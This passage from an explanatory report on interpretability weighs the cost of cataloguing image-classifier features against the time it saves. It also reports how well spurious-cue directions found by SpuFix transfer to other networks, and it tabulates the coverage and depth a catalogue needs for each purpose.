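A full catalogue is easier to justify if many people use it. Suppose it takes *C* hours to make, and answering a question takes *s* hours without it and *u* hours with it. The catalogue saves time overall after *C*/(*s* − *u*) questions. If *C* is 2,000 and the catalogue cuts a targeted search from 13 hours to three, it takes 200 questions to recover the time spent making it. A developer with only three questions would spend less time searching for the answers directly.

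When a new model replaces the old one, the catalogue's value depends on how many entries still apply. Suppose 60 per cent do, and checking an old entry takes a tenth as long as writing a new one. Checking every entry takes 200 hours and rewriting the other 40 per cent takes 800, so the update takes 1,000 hours, half as long as the original catalogue. After another 100 questions, the updated catalogue has saved as much time as the update took.

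The best evidence on whether features carry over to other networks comes from SpuFix, the method Neuhaus and colleagues used to transfer their spurious directions to other classifiers without new labelling. For each direction, they measured its contribution on the category's training photographs and found the direction in the new network that varied most closely with it. They then subtracted the new direction's positive contributions as before. The table shows scores on the test with isolated cues, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score SpuFix closed.

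| Classifier | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network used in the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 6% |
| BEiT-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 | 8% |
| EVA-G CLIP | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |
| ViT-L CLIP | 0.912 | 0.914 | 2% |

The correction helped every classifier in the table, including transformers, so some of the original list applies to other networks. But the gains were much smaller than in the network where the researchers found the features. The stronger classifiers had less to correct, and a single matching direction may capture only part of how a different network represents the cue.

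The features probably carry over because the networks learned from the same photographs. A ViT-B trained only on the standard ImageNet scored 0.850, but one first trained on a larger version scored 0.917. The larger version has separate categories for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which makes a network less likely to treat them as signs of hummingbirds and koalas. A list of misleading cues may therefore remain useful as long as developers keep using the same data, even if they change the network's design.

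Training methods also seem to matter. Kang found that networks of the same design relied on spurious cues to substantially different degrees depending on how they were trained. Singla and colleagues used pictures labelled with the help of one network to test 42 others, and found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. They reused the labelled pictures, which worked for every model, rather than the descriptions of neurons. A cataloguer should therefore save the test pictures for each entry, since they make it much easier to check whether a new model has the same feature.

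A catalogue can also remain useful after the model itself is no longer in practical use. Researchers were still studying InceptionV1 in 2025, eleven years after its introduction, and the illustrated guide to its early layers gave them known neurons to compare their results with. For most other models, a developer can avoid writing entries that no one reads by describing units only when a question requires it and saving each entry for later users.

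The table summarises the coverage and depth that each purpose requires.

| Purpose | Coverage | Depth | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding misleading cues | The five to ten units that contribute most to each category | A brief look, then tests with pictures of the cue alone | Removing patches one at a time |
| Auditing against known requirements | An automatic index of every unit in the layers audited | Close study of influential units that match nothing expected | Testing the model on generated pictures of each cue |
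| Editing or steering | Nearly all units that carry the feature | A test of how each edit changes behaviour | Retraining on altered pictures |
| Comparing models | Every unit, processed by a program | Brief descriptions made the same way for each model | A random sample of units, or the same behavioural tests for each model |
| Making scientific discoveries | Influential units that experts can't name | Detailed study, with evidence from outside the network | Linear probes for ideas that experts already have |
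| Showing that a feature is absent | Every feature, and whatever the list leaves out | Tests over each unit's whole range of activation | A limited claim about measured effects on stated pictures |
| General reference | Every unit of a model that will stay in use | A tested description with its known limits | Describing units on request and saving the entries |
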